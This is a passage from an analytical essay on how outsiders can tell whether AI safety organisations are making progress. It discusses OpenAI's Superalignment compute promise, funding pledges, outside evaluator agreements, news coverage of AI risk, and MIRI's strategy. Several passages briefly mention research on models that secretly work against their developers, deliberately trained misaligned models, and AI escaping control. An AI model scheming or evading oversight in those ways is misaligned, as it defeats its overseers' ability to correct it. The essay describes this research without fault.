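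A company that breaks a promise also differs from the hypocrites in these stories, who were doing what they condemned. The company may have intended to keep the promise when it made it, in which case it sent no false signal at the time. But outsiders can't observe its intentions, and the company would claim to have been sincere either way. Outsiders may find it easier to believe an organisation that lost money by changing course than one that changed course and got to launch a product.

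People can also be judged harshly for admitting in advance that they may not live up to a principle. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (Huppert, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) reports six studies, with 3,545 participants, of how people judge those who take a flexible position on honesty, for example that it is sometimes acceptable to lie. Participants penalised people with flexible positions more than hypocrites who preached strict honesty and did not practise it, even when the flexible people acted as they said they would. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Huppert concludes that this helps to explain why hypocrisy is so common.

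The two sets of results seem to conflict, perhaps because the speakers admitted different things. Jordan's honest hypocrites called the behaviour wrong and confessed that they sometimes did it, while Huppert's flexible speakers said that it was sometimes right, which weakened the principle itself. If so, a company might do better to say "we may not always manage to meet this standard" than "this standard does not always apply". But the second statement could be more accurate. A company that would release a model without its promised tests if a competitor was about to overtake it ought to say so when it makes the promise, even if a promise without exceptions would sound better.

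Dong and colleagues (2021) found a "Calculating Hypocrites Effect", in which people react more harshly to hypocrites they see as competent, even in an unrelated field. People may assume that a competent person planned the deception. AI companies employ some of the world's most sought-after researchers, so they may find it hard to persuade people that they broke a promise by accident.

In all these experiments, participants read what someone had said and what that person then did. In real life, most people would learn of an AI safety organisation's promise, if at all, from a news report that the organisation had broken it. Donors, staff and committed followers are more likely to have known about the promise beforehand and acted on it, for example by giving money or taking a job, so they have more reason to feel deceived.

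It can also be unclear whether an organisation has broken its promise. Everyone can see whether a president has sent troops, but a company that promises to stop developing a model if its safeguards are inadequate usually decides what counts as adequate. It could continue and say that it has kept its word, and outsiders would need access to its internal tests to show otherwise. Setting a date and naming an outside judge makes a promise easier to enforce but also makes a breach easier to spot, so an organisation that only wants to look trustworthy has a reason to keep its promises vague.

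## What organisations announce: money, staff and research results

People can disagree about whether a company has kept a promise even when the promise includes a number and a date. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on aligning very capable AI systems, and gave itself four years to solve the problem. A year later, outsiders disagreed about how much computing power this was, which work it covered and whether the company had broken its promise. Announcements of grants, new staff and outside evaluators can be just as hard to interpret.

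### The launch of Superalignment

The promise comes from OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), in which Jan Leike, then head of alignment, and Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, announced the Superalignment team, which they would lead together. The team's task was to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Leike and Sutskever thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade and might cause human extinction.

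They admitted that nobody at OpenAI knew how to do this. Existing methods depend on people judging what an AI system does, and people will not be able to judge a system much smarter than they are. The team therefore planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on a vast amount of computing power. To trust this system, they would need a way to train it on tasks that people find hard to judge, partly with other AI systems helping to judge. They would also need to search the system's behaviour and inner workings for problems. To test their methods, they would deliberately train some misaligned models and see whether the methods caught them.

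The goal was to solve the core technical problems in four years, by July 2027. Leike and Sutskever called this incredibly ambitious and did not guarantee success, but they were optimistic. They said many ideas had shown promise in early experiments, measures of progress were improving, and researchers could study many of the problems in existing models. In a footnote, they said solving the problem would include convincing other specialists that it had been solved. This gave outsiders a sign of success to wait for, though probably few of them read the footnote.

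The announcement was good evidence that OpenAI was working on the problem. It was weaker evidence that the work was advancing, since it mentioned promising experiments without giving their results. The only evidence that the work was on track was the optimism in the announcement, which was also meant to recruit researchers, who might not join a team that expected to fail.

The team was also less new than it sounded. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reports that most members of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined it. Anyone who knew about the old team and counted the new one as an addition would have counted many people twice.

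### A fifth of what?

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", to be used over four years. Later purchases would not increase that amount. If the company had secured 100 units by then and another 900 over the next four years, the promise would cover 20 units, or 2% of the total.

Even Leike sometimes left out the qualification. AIwire quotes his tweet that "20% of compute is not a small amount" ("compute" means computing power). The South China Morning Post's wording of the promise could be read as including computing power secured over the following four years. A year later, five US senators asked OpenAI about the 20% as if it were a share of all the company's computing power, and Lawfare, a website about law and national security, described it the same way.

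Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports that the company replied to the senators that it would keep the promise. OpenAI added that it had always meant the promise to cover safety work across the whole company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, repeated this in a post that NDTV reproduced.

| Who described the promise | 20% of what | For what |
|---|---|---|
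| OpenAI, July 2023 | Computing power secured by then | Solving superintelligence alignment |
| Lawfare, after the team had gone | OpenAI's computing resources | The Superalignment team |
| Members of the US Senate, July 2024 | OpenAI's computing resources | Research on AI safety |
| Altman, August 2024 | "The computing resources" | Safety efforts across the company |

The original announcement gives OpenAI some support, because OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" and expected many other teams to contribute. But all of those teams were supposed to help align superintelligence, and OpenAI described making current products such as ChatGPT safer as additional work. If that work also counts towards the 20%, OpenAI could meet much of its promise by doing what it would have done anyway.

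Altman's version leaves out "secured to date", which makes the promise sound larger, and adds safety work across the company, which makes it easier to keep. An outsider who heard only this version might think that OpenAI was now spending a fifth of all its computing power on preventing catastrophe, although the original promise covered less computing power and Altman's version includes much safety work with other aims.

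### What the team received

In May 2024, less than a year after the launch, Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other. OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other parts of the company.

For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to six people familiar with the team's work. All six said the team had never received close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got a much smaller amount in the company's ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter, and the managers routinely refused its requests for more. One source said the shortage had prevented the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

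One of the sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little by May 2024 without breaking its promise, and could in principle still catch up by July 2027 through other teams. But if OpenAI had intended to catch up, it would have had little reason to keep refusing requests from the team it had set up for the purpose.

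Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not answer his request for comment. The sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, dismissed Altman, who soon returned. One said the team had been short of computing power from the beginning. But they agreed on the main point, and Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Outsiders would need OpenAI's internal records to check the exact share of computing power the team received.

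Staff also had a financial reason to keep quiet. Kahn reports that people leaving OpenAI had to sign an agreement under which they could lose shares in the company if they criticised it. Altman said he had not known about this provision, that OpenAI had never used it and that the company was changing its paperwork. While the provision existed, outsiders could not infer from former staff's silence that nothing was wrong.

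The team did produce some research, including experiments published in December 2023 in which a less powerful AI model controlled a more powerful one. This is relevant to the team's goal because people would be less powerful than a superintelligence they had to control. But nobody has a superintelligence to test, so the experiments could not show that the method would work on one. A headline about a weak AI controlling a strong one might easily give readers the impression that it would.

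### Two farewells

The team's leaders gave opposite messages when they left, and Fortune (2024) reported both. Sutskever wrote that he was confident that OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence "that is both safe and beneficial". Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike also said, according to *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, an online post that collected their statements, that OpenAI should put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models. He listed security, monitoring and alignment among the problems to solve, and was concerned that "we aren't on a trajectory to get there".

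Someone who saw only Sutskever's message would have thought the work was on track, while Leike's alone would have given the opposite impression. Leike's is probably the better evidence. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever had taken no part in running the team since the dispute over Altman, so Leike knew more about its recent work. Departing staff also had more to lose by criticising OpenAI than by praising it, and people often speak kindly of an employer they are leaving. But Leike had lost a long argument with the company's leaders about its priorities, which may have made him more pessimistic about everything else it did.

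Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike in their reply. As Kahn describes it, they wanted to put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical ways to make future, more powerful models safe. This would be a change in research priorities, which a company can make for good reasons, but it doesn't explain why the team had been short of computing power while OpenAI still described its work as vital.

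More people left in the following months, and Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reports that the company had lost nearly half the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence. An outsider who remembered the launch but missed the later news would still believe a large team was at work.

### A billion dollars, and for what

Announcements of money have a similar problem, because a large total can cover many purposes. In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, pledged to give away $1 billion over the next year. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) lists causes including life science and health research, and AI's effects on jobs, the economy and mental health, especially children's.

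Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) also mentions a programme on "A.I. resilience", which will cover the safety of AI models, the safety of AI tools for young people, and preparation for biological threats, including natural ones. Neither outlet gives an amount for reducing catastrophic risk from AI. A reader who saw only Observer's headline might guess that half of the $1 billion was for AI safety, and that all of that half was for preventing a catastrophe.

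The size of the pledge also depends on what one compares it with.

| OpenAI's non-profit | Amount |
|---|---|
| Grants to all causes in 2024 | $7.6 million |
| Amount of this for superalignment research at the University of California, Berkeley | $950,000 |
| Pledge of March 2026, for the next year | $1 billion |
| Pledge of October 2025, with no time frame | $25 billion |
| Value of its stake in OpenAI | About $130 billion |

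The pledge is about 130 times what the non-profit gave away in 2024, but less than 1% of the value of its stake in the company. At $1 billion a year, giving away $25 billion would take 25 years. All these comparisons are accurate, and an organisation can choose the one that suits it. The stake is not cash, and much of its value presumably comes from investors' hopes that OpenAI will sell more capable AI. The foundation would therefore have more to spend on reducing the risks of AI if OpenAI succeeded in building the technology that might cause them.

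The foundation has some record of paying what it promises. It announced a $50 million programme for community organisations in 2025 and gave $40.5 million of this to 208 of them the same year, according to Observer. It is harder to see what the money achieves. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor who specialises in non-profits, told WTOP News that financial filings are not well suited to showing whether OpenAI is achieving its mission. He thought it equally important to ask whether its product serves humanity.

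Announcements of new staff can mislead in the same way as announcements of sums of money. The foundation hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving, which funds AI safety groups. Someone who knew this might take the hire as a sign that the foundation was serious about AI safety, but Trefethen runs its work on life sciences and curing diseases.

### How many people work on it

In 2023 one estimate put the number of full-time technical AI safety researchers at about 300. Perhaps 100,000 researchers were working on AI in general, or more than 300 for each safety researcher. OpenAI then had about 400 staff, around seven of whom worked on aligning systems more capable than people. Its Superalignment team still had about 25 members when it ended, which was an increase even though the team had lost its leaders.

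These numbers are now out of date. The ratio was also only a rough guide to the balance between safety and capabilities, because many of the 100,000 were not trying to build more powerful general systems. And if 300 people were enough to solve the problem, the number working on other things would not matter.

Newer figures depend heavily on whom the researchers count. The *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* includes only people who work on safety full-time, so it leaves out an academic who spends half the week on it. In 2026 one alignment researcher tried to add up all the work done on AI safety since 2001, counting part-time work in proportion to the time spent. The total was between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years, where a person-year is one person working full-time for a year. Most of the estimates came from AI models, whose answers differed, so even this wide range may be wrong.

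### Letting outsiders in

A company can also announce that it will let outsiders check its work. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as its employees, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering them "deep access" to its internal models and systems.

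In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and thinks highly of the four organisations, but argues that the agreements provide less than Altman promised. OpenAI will give each evaluator access to some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what the evaluation needs. An evaluator with limited access may have to know in advance what to ask for, whereas an employee can look into something unexpected when it comes up.

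Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether the company would notice. They will publish two reports. Under the terms, OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, they may say so and explain how this limits their conclusions.

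These are fairly strong protections, and the last one is particularly useful to outsiders, who normally can't tell whether an organisation has left something out. But a good report would describe particular models at a particular time, and would not show that OpenAI knew how to align much more capable ones.

In its announcement, OpenAI connected the agreements with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. According to Mowshowitz, it did not mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI may well be keeping its promise under the Accord but falling short of Altman's pledge. Similarly, it said that it was upholding its 20% promise but described a broader purpose than the one it had announced. Mowshowitz hopes that the November agreements are a step towards full access, in which case OpenAI would be fulfilling Altman's pledge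 late rather than breaking it.

### How much of the problem is solved?

Leike and Sutskever called superintelligence alignment a "tractable machine learning problem". Leopold Aschenbrenner, who contributed to their announcement, wrote in the same year that alignment research was not on track. He saw no contradiction, because he thought the problem was solvable if enough good researchers worked on it. Outsiders who hear a company call alignment solvable may mistake a claim about what people could achieve for a forecast of what they will achieve.

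One reader of Aschenbrenner's essay warned that if people believe alignment is solvable, AI companies will feel free to go faster, and politicians and journalists will assume that clever people have the problem under control. The reader offered no evidence that this was happening. Such an effect seems more plausible among politicians who meet AI companies regularly than among people who pay little attention to the subject.

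The researcher who added up the person-years also guessed that 10% to 20% of the work was complete, based partly on a comparison with other engineering problems. Making steam engines reasonably safe took perhaps 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, and rocketry took about 3.5 million up to the end of the Apollo moon landings. The researcher thought AI safety was probably harder than steam engine safety and easier than rocketry.

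A rough calculation shows why 20% could be both encouraging and alarming. The middle of the researcher's range for the work done so far is about 10,000 person-years. If that work has solved 10% to 20% of the problem, another 40,000 to 90,000 person-years remain, which would take a thousand full-time researchers 40 to 90 years. It would take less time if the field kept growing or if AI systems did much of the research, but the researcher still thought the work would very likely not be finished before superintelligence arrived, and wanted the field to grow more than twice as fast. A headline saying that scientists had solved a fifth of the alignment problem would leave out this warning.

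The percentage also depends on the assumption that today's work will still be useful later. Shapira argues in *The Facade of AI Safety Will Crumble* that almost none of it will be. He compares today's AI systems to early computers. Engineers once had to understand the quirks of vacuum tubes to predict what a computer would do, but nobody needs to study transistors to predict what a modern program will do. He likens AI companies' study of the quirks of models such as Claude to psychoanalysis. He expects these quirks to stop mattering once systems become extremely good at achieving goals, and he thinks hardly anybody is working on how to control such systems.

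If Shapira is right, the field could publish hundreds of sound results and be no closer to safety. But his argument depends heavily on the analogy, as one of his readers pointed out. Modern programs are predictable because engineers designed computers to hide the details of the hardware from them. AI systems acquire their behaviour through training, so it isn't obvious that their quirks will disappear as they improve. Shapira also asks for donations to his show, *Doom Debates*, at the end of the article, so he may have a reason to overstate his case, just as companies can.

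### Safety-washing or real progress?

Shapira accuses companies of faking their work on the problem, a version of the safety-washing charge. People made the same charge about OpenAI's Superalignment team after its leaders resigned. One commenter on the post about the resignations called the team's big promises "safety-washing and virtue signaling", and argued that OpenAI would only ever do alignment work that did not slow its race to build more capable AI.

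Another commenter thought this treated OpenAI as if everyone there had the same motives. Leike and Sutskever probably wanted the team because they cared about alignment, while others at the company may have accepted it as a compromise or because it looked good. If publicity had been the only aim, OpenAI could have spent the money on marketing and lobbying, since most politicians had probably never heard of Superalignment. It would also have had little reason to publish specialised research on AI policy.

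The first commenter replied that the motives of the team's leaders do not matter much if the people who control the budget only want good publicity. They added that the publicity might help OpenAI later, because it could point to a long record of taking the risks seriously if the public became frightened of AI and governments threatened to take over or ban the research.

The reports about computing power fit both accounts. A company that wanted only publicity would have withheld computing power from the team after the launch, but so might a company in which the team's supporters had lost an internal struggle. The difference hardly matters to outsiders judging whether the work was on track, because the team was short of computing power either way, but it does matter when they judge the next announcement. If OpenAI was sincere in 2023 and its priorities later changed, a new promise might be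 sincere too, though outsiders would want to know what would prevent it from failing in the same way.

The usual defence of current safety work is that most engineering becomes safe through many small improvements, as engineers add precautions, find weaknesses and fix them. The researcher who made the 10% to 20% estimate expects AI to become safe in the same way, as aircraft and nuclear plants did, and doubts that everything depends on one great discovery. On this view, an announcement that a new model deceives its users less often reports modest but real progress, even if the company also hopes the announcement will sell more subscriptions.

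That defence is weaker for superintelligence than for aircraft. Engineers can study a crash and improve the next plane, but if a superintelligent system escaped human control, there might be no second attempt. Small improvements would then help only if they carried over to systems that nobody had yet tested. Guest and colleagues proposed that researchers say whether they expect a new method to carry over in this way. Leike and Sutskever's announcement was unusually candid by that standard, since they told readers that existing methods would not work on a superintelligence.

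## How the news portrays AI safety organisations

Most people who hear about an announcement like OpenAI's hear about it from a journalist. A news report might omit the admission that existing methods would fail on a superintelligence, or put it in the headline. Researchers study such choices through content analysis, a systematic count of what articles say and whom they quote.

None of the content analyses described here has a category for AI safety organisations or counts how often articles say their work is succeeding. The researchers sorted people into broader groups, such as business, science and civil society. An alignment researcher at Anthropic would usually count as business, one at a university as science, and a PauseAI campaigner as civil society. The studies can show which groups journalists listen to and which dangers they write about, but not how they portray AI safety organisations.

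### Whom journalists quote

In 2018 the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, carried out an influential early count of AI articles in six British news outlets. Its *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* reports that nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives. According to the institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, 33% of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

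*Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) examined 1,588 articles from eight American, British, German and Swiss newspapers, published in the two years up to November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Coders noted each interpretation of AI and who offered it. Journalists offered 63% of these, business people 13% and scientists 12%. Interest groups, which would include campaigners, offered only a marginal share.

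The researchers also used software to count the people and organisations named in the articles. Politicians came first in this count, with 33%, although the coders had traced only 3% of the interpretations to them. An article can mention a politician several times without reporting what the politician thinks of AI. Similarly, counting how often the news mentions an AI safety organisation would not show how often the organisation gets to explain its work.

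Later studies disagree about how far business dominates. *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, by Lüders, Promies and colleagues, examined 905 articles in ten German newspapers and magazines and found that business people and scientists each made up 30% of those quoted. But when grouped by the type of expertise they offered, people who develop AI outnumbered those who study how it works by two to one.

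*Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) found that 67% of the people quoted in a sample of *New York Times* articles worked for commercial technology companies. Only 3.5% of the people mentioned came from civil society organisations. Barakat also noticed that the newspaper called some industry employees "AI experts" but a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". Her figures deserve less weight than the German ones because she does not give the number of articles and works for a firm that studies the politics of technology. *Concentrated, Corporate, and Camouflaged*, a study of 777 articles on five Indonesian news sites, also found that a clear majority of sources came from business.

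| Study | Period | Sources from business | Sources from science or universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute | 2018 | 33% | Just over half the industry share |
| Zai and colleagues, leaving out journalists | November 2020–November 2022 | 36% | 31% |
| Lüders and colleagues | November 2022–April 2024 | 30% | 30% |
| Barakat | January–March 2024 | 67% | Not given separately |
| *Concentrated, Corporate, and Camouflaged* | January–June 2024 | 56% | 13% |

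An open letter in March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, may have changed whom German newspapers quoted about chatbots. Before the letter, they mostly quoted users or people affected by chatbots. In April, AI developers and people discussing the ethics of AI each outnumbered this group, but the change did not last. Lüders and colleagues suggest that the letter made journalists look for experts, but could not rule out other causes.

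### How much of the news is about catastrophe

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used a language model to list the negative effects of AI described in English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The model found 47,731 negative effects in 16,312 articles. Existential risks ranked fifth of six categories, above only environmental risks and below categories such as risks to society and to legal rights. The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls, so the ranking may not hold for newspapers that charge readers.

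Coverage became more alarming after the launch of ChatGPT. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that the share of articles with language about danger, including deception, weapons and crime, rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. In passages about risky situations, however, AI was part of the situation only about 48% of the time.

Some of the alarm in North American coverage of AI may reflect how journalists there write about the news in general. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, had two language models judge the tone and the moral of 8,924 articles about AI from North America, China, India and the Middle East. About 33% of the North American articles were negative, compared with 13% to 15% elsewhere. But 41% of North American articles on other subjects were negative. The North American articles about AI were also 15 percentage points more likely to have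 a cautionary moral, and this gap shrank to 5 points once the researchers accounted for tone. The articles on other subjects all contained "AI" somewhere, so they were not a random sample of the news.

If this is right, North American newspapers may be more likely to cover an AI safety organisation that issues a warning than one that reports a modest improvement. Readers would then hear more about the danger than about the work to reduce it, whether that work was going well or badly.

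Journalists can also make AI safety organisations' work seem futile without mentioning it. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study which found that newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil tended to treat AI's impact as unavoidable but its direction as uncertain. A reader who thinks nobody can stop AI has little reason to follow the progress of a group trying to pause it. João Magalhães, one of the researchers, said this coverage served the interests of large technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance.

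Content analysis cannot show whether readers believed or remembered these articles, and it gives each article equal weight regardless of how many people read or shared it. Experiments like Hoes and Gilardi's are better at measuring effects, but reading a few headlines in one sitting is very different from following the news for years. The samples also end by October 2024, so they don't cover the incidents of 2026.

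### From the paper to the headline

Exaggeration in science news may start before a story reaches journalists, although they often get the blame. In *Association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) collected 462 press releases about health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011. They compared each one with the paper it described and with any news stories that followed, 668 in all.

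They looked for three kinds of exaggeration: more direct advice to readers than the paper gave, stronger claims that one thing causes another than the paper made, and conclusions about people drawn from research on animals or cells. For example, a paper might report that wine drinkers have higher rates of cancer. "Drinking wine might increase cancer risk" is a stronger claim, and "drinking wine increases cancer risk" is stronger still, because something else about wine drinkers could explain the difference.

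| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News that contained it if the press release did | News that contained it if the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

So news stories were about three to nine times as likely to exaggerate when the press release did. The researchers also give odds ratios, which describe the same result accurately but sound more dramatic. For conclusions about people, the odds ratio is 56, because the odds that a story exaggerated were roughly 6 to 1 when the press release did and roughly 1 to 9 when it didn't.

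The study shows an association, so it does not prove that journalists copied the exaggeration from the press release. A scientist who overstated a finding to the press office may also have overstated it in interviews. But journalists with little time rely heavily on press releases, so copying is a plausible explanation.

Exaggeration did not clearly help universities get into the news. Of the press releases that exaggerated a claim about cause and effect, 57% led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. Press releases with caveats were no less likely to get coverage than those without. AI researchers might therefore not lose coverage by adding Guest and colleagues' proposed sentence about more capable systems.

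Press offices may also be able to exaggerate less. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* found that the share of sampled press releases that overstated cause and effect fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015, after the study by Sumner and colleagues was widely publicised. The samples were small, so the fall may be partly due to chance. Exaggeration in the news did not fall significantly.

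The same thing could happen in AI safety. Suppose a company's researchers report in a paper that a training method made two small models give fewer deceptive answers. The company announces this as "a step towards honest AI", and a newspaper runs the headline "Scientists teach AI to stop lying". Each writer has added only a little, but a reader of the headline may think that researchers have solved a problem they have barely begun to study. Warnings can be exaggerated in the same way, for example if "could" becomes "will". The paper itself may also contain exaggerated claims, because AI companies often publish research on their own websites before independent scientists have reviewed it.

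### The warning expert, the rescuer and the "doomer"

Some portrayals of people who work on AI risk keep returning. The examples here illustrate them, but cannot show how common they are.

Experts quoted warning about AI are usually scientists or officials whose standing makes a frightening claim newsworthy. In June 2023, for example, many British newspapers reported a warning by an adviser to Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that AI could become powerful enough to kill many people within two years. Readers who remember the two years but not the word "could" may now consider the warning a false alarm. In 2025 Nolan's headline about the open letter against superintelligence listed Prince Harry, Richard Branson and Steve Bannon ahead of the "AI godfathers", a name for scientists whose research made modern AI possible. That name gives readers a reason to think the scientists are competent,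 but no information about whether anyone is close to making AI safe.

The rescuer is an organisation or person working on a solution. In July 2023, for example, AIwire's headline about OpenAI's Superalignment team described an "Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI". The headline accurately reported an aim rather than a success, but it still presented OpenAI as the one dealing with the danger.

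Barakat found a related pattern in the *New York Times*, which sometimes portrayed pairs of companies or countries as hero and villain, including Anthropic and OpenAI. This comparison can mislead readers about progress, because the more careful of two companies may still not be careful enough. A company can also stop being seen as the hero, as Anthropic risked when it dropped its promise to pause.

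"Doomer" is a mocking word for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, Semafor, 7 December 2025) describes the attitude behind the word without using it, reporting that some investors and technologists dismiss fears about AI as science fiction. The title of Horvathova's dissertation on how British news portrays AI as an existential threat, *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, also links these fears to science fiction.

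Calling someone a "doomer" attributes their warnings to their temperament. Readers who accept this have a reason to ignore a doomer who says alignment research is not on track, because they would expect a doomer to say so however well it was going. Some warnings may deserve to be dismissed, but readers would have to look at the arguments to find out which.

### Who pays for the fellows

On 13 October 2023 Politico published the best-known portrayal of AI safety as a donor-funded lobby. Bordelon (2023), in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In the article's subheading, Politico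 warned that the network was pushing "AI apocalypse" up the agenda, which could crowd out other concerns and benefit leading AI companies with ties to the network.

Four days later, Fortune (2023) wrote that the Politico report had revealed an organisation "covertly wielding influence across Washington". In the report's opening sentence, Bordelon had written only that the organisation was paying the fellows' salaries. A claim can therefore become stronger when one news outlet reports on another, just as it can when a newspaper reports on a press release.

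The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, trains such fellows and helps them find one- or two-year placements. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* reports that Horizon's first funder, Open Philanthropy, was also an early backer of OpenAI. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest because the fellows may work on policies in which their funder has an interest. Horizon replies in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* that its programme is "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that it does not screen applicants for ideology.

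Both sides may be right. A programme that chooses fellows fairly and never tells them what to think can still increase the number of people in Congress who take the risk of extinction seriously, because such people are more likely to apply. Whether this is a problem depends partly on who would advise legislators otherwise. An office with no AI specialist might rely on lobbyists paid by companies.

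Donors also pay for journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays reporters and places them in newsrooms. In late 2025 one of its fellows at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against non-profits that criticised it. Tani reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid for the reporting, not about the reporting itself. The article mentioned the Future of Life Institute, which partly funds Tarbell. NBC then added a note about the connection.

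Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's director, answered that "Tarbell never directs coverage, assignments, or angles" and accused OpenAI of trying to discredit the reporting without addressing its findings. Coefficient Giving, another of Tarbell's funders, said it was not involved in coverage decisions. OpenAI declined to comment to Semafor. Tarbell says it judges applicants on journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideology, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*.

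But a funder can influence the news without changing any article, by paying for more reporters to cover one subject. In *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism (2025) offered most fellows $60,000 to $80,000 and told applicants that journalists can "drive engagement with specific policy proposals". Tani thinks editors should be wary of reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view, though he also credits the fellows with scoops, some critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Semafor itself briefly had a Tarbell fellow.

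AI companies also fund newsrooms. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024) describes a programme for local news organisations, and in May 2025 the Lenfest Institute (2025) announced that ProPublica and four others would join it. This money is mainly for helping newsrooms use AI, for example to win subscribers or sort tips from the public, whereas Tarbell pays people to report on AI. A newsroom might still hesitate to offend a company that funds it.

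In 2023 critics suspected AI safety donors of helping leading AI companies, but in 2025 OpenAI and its allies suspected largely the same donors of turning the press against the industry. Coefficient Giving could have divided interests, since it has ties to Anthropic and funds critics of AI companies. Either accusation gives outsiders a reason to doubt the donors' motives, but neither is evidence about whether the research they fund is succeeding.

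## A change of strategy at a research institute: MIRI, 2017 to 2026

Donors and committed followers can be years out of date on an AI safety organisation's progress, even though they can read what it publishes about itself instead of waiting for the news. In December 2020 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, announced that its main research project had largely failed, but some of its followers still didn't know this in 2022.

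MIRI had changed course before. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. He assumed that a more intelligent AI would also be more moral, but came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. For some years it mainly built a community of people interested in existential risk. By its own account, it began to focus on the mathematical theory of how AI systems reason and make decisions in 2013 (MIRI, 2024).

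### Research behind closed doors

MIRI called 2017 "a big transitional year" because it took on new projects that relied much more on programming. Most AI systems learn through many small automatic adjustments, and even their developers struggle to understand the result. MIRI hoped to find an entirely different basis for AI that researchers could understand and align from the start. That winter, MIRI (2017) reported that donations had passed the last of its three fundraising targets.

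A year later, in *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018), Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, announced that MIRI would keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. He feared that a better understanding of how to align powerful AI might also help people build it. Researchers had told him that they thought more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private. Explaining half-finished ideas to outsiders also took time, and MIRI was in a hurry.

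Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks, including making it harder for donors to tell whether the work deserved their support. They might have found this hard even with full access, because MIRI's aim was "deconfusion", which Soares described as learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He admitted that the evidence for deconfusion was mostly abstract argument, with few concrete demonstrations.

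He did share his optimism with outsiders. He wrote that none of the researchers expected the work to die soon, and that with enough good engineers it was "very possible" that they would clear up the confusion in time. He also stressed that MIRI was not trying to do outreach, since plenty of other people were.

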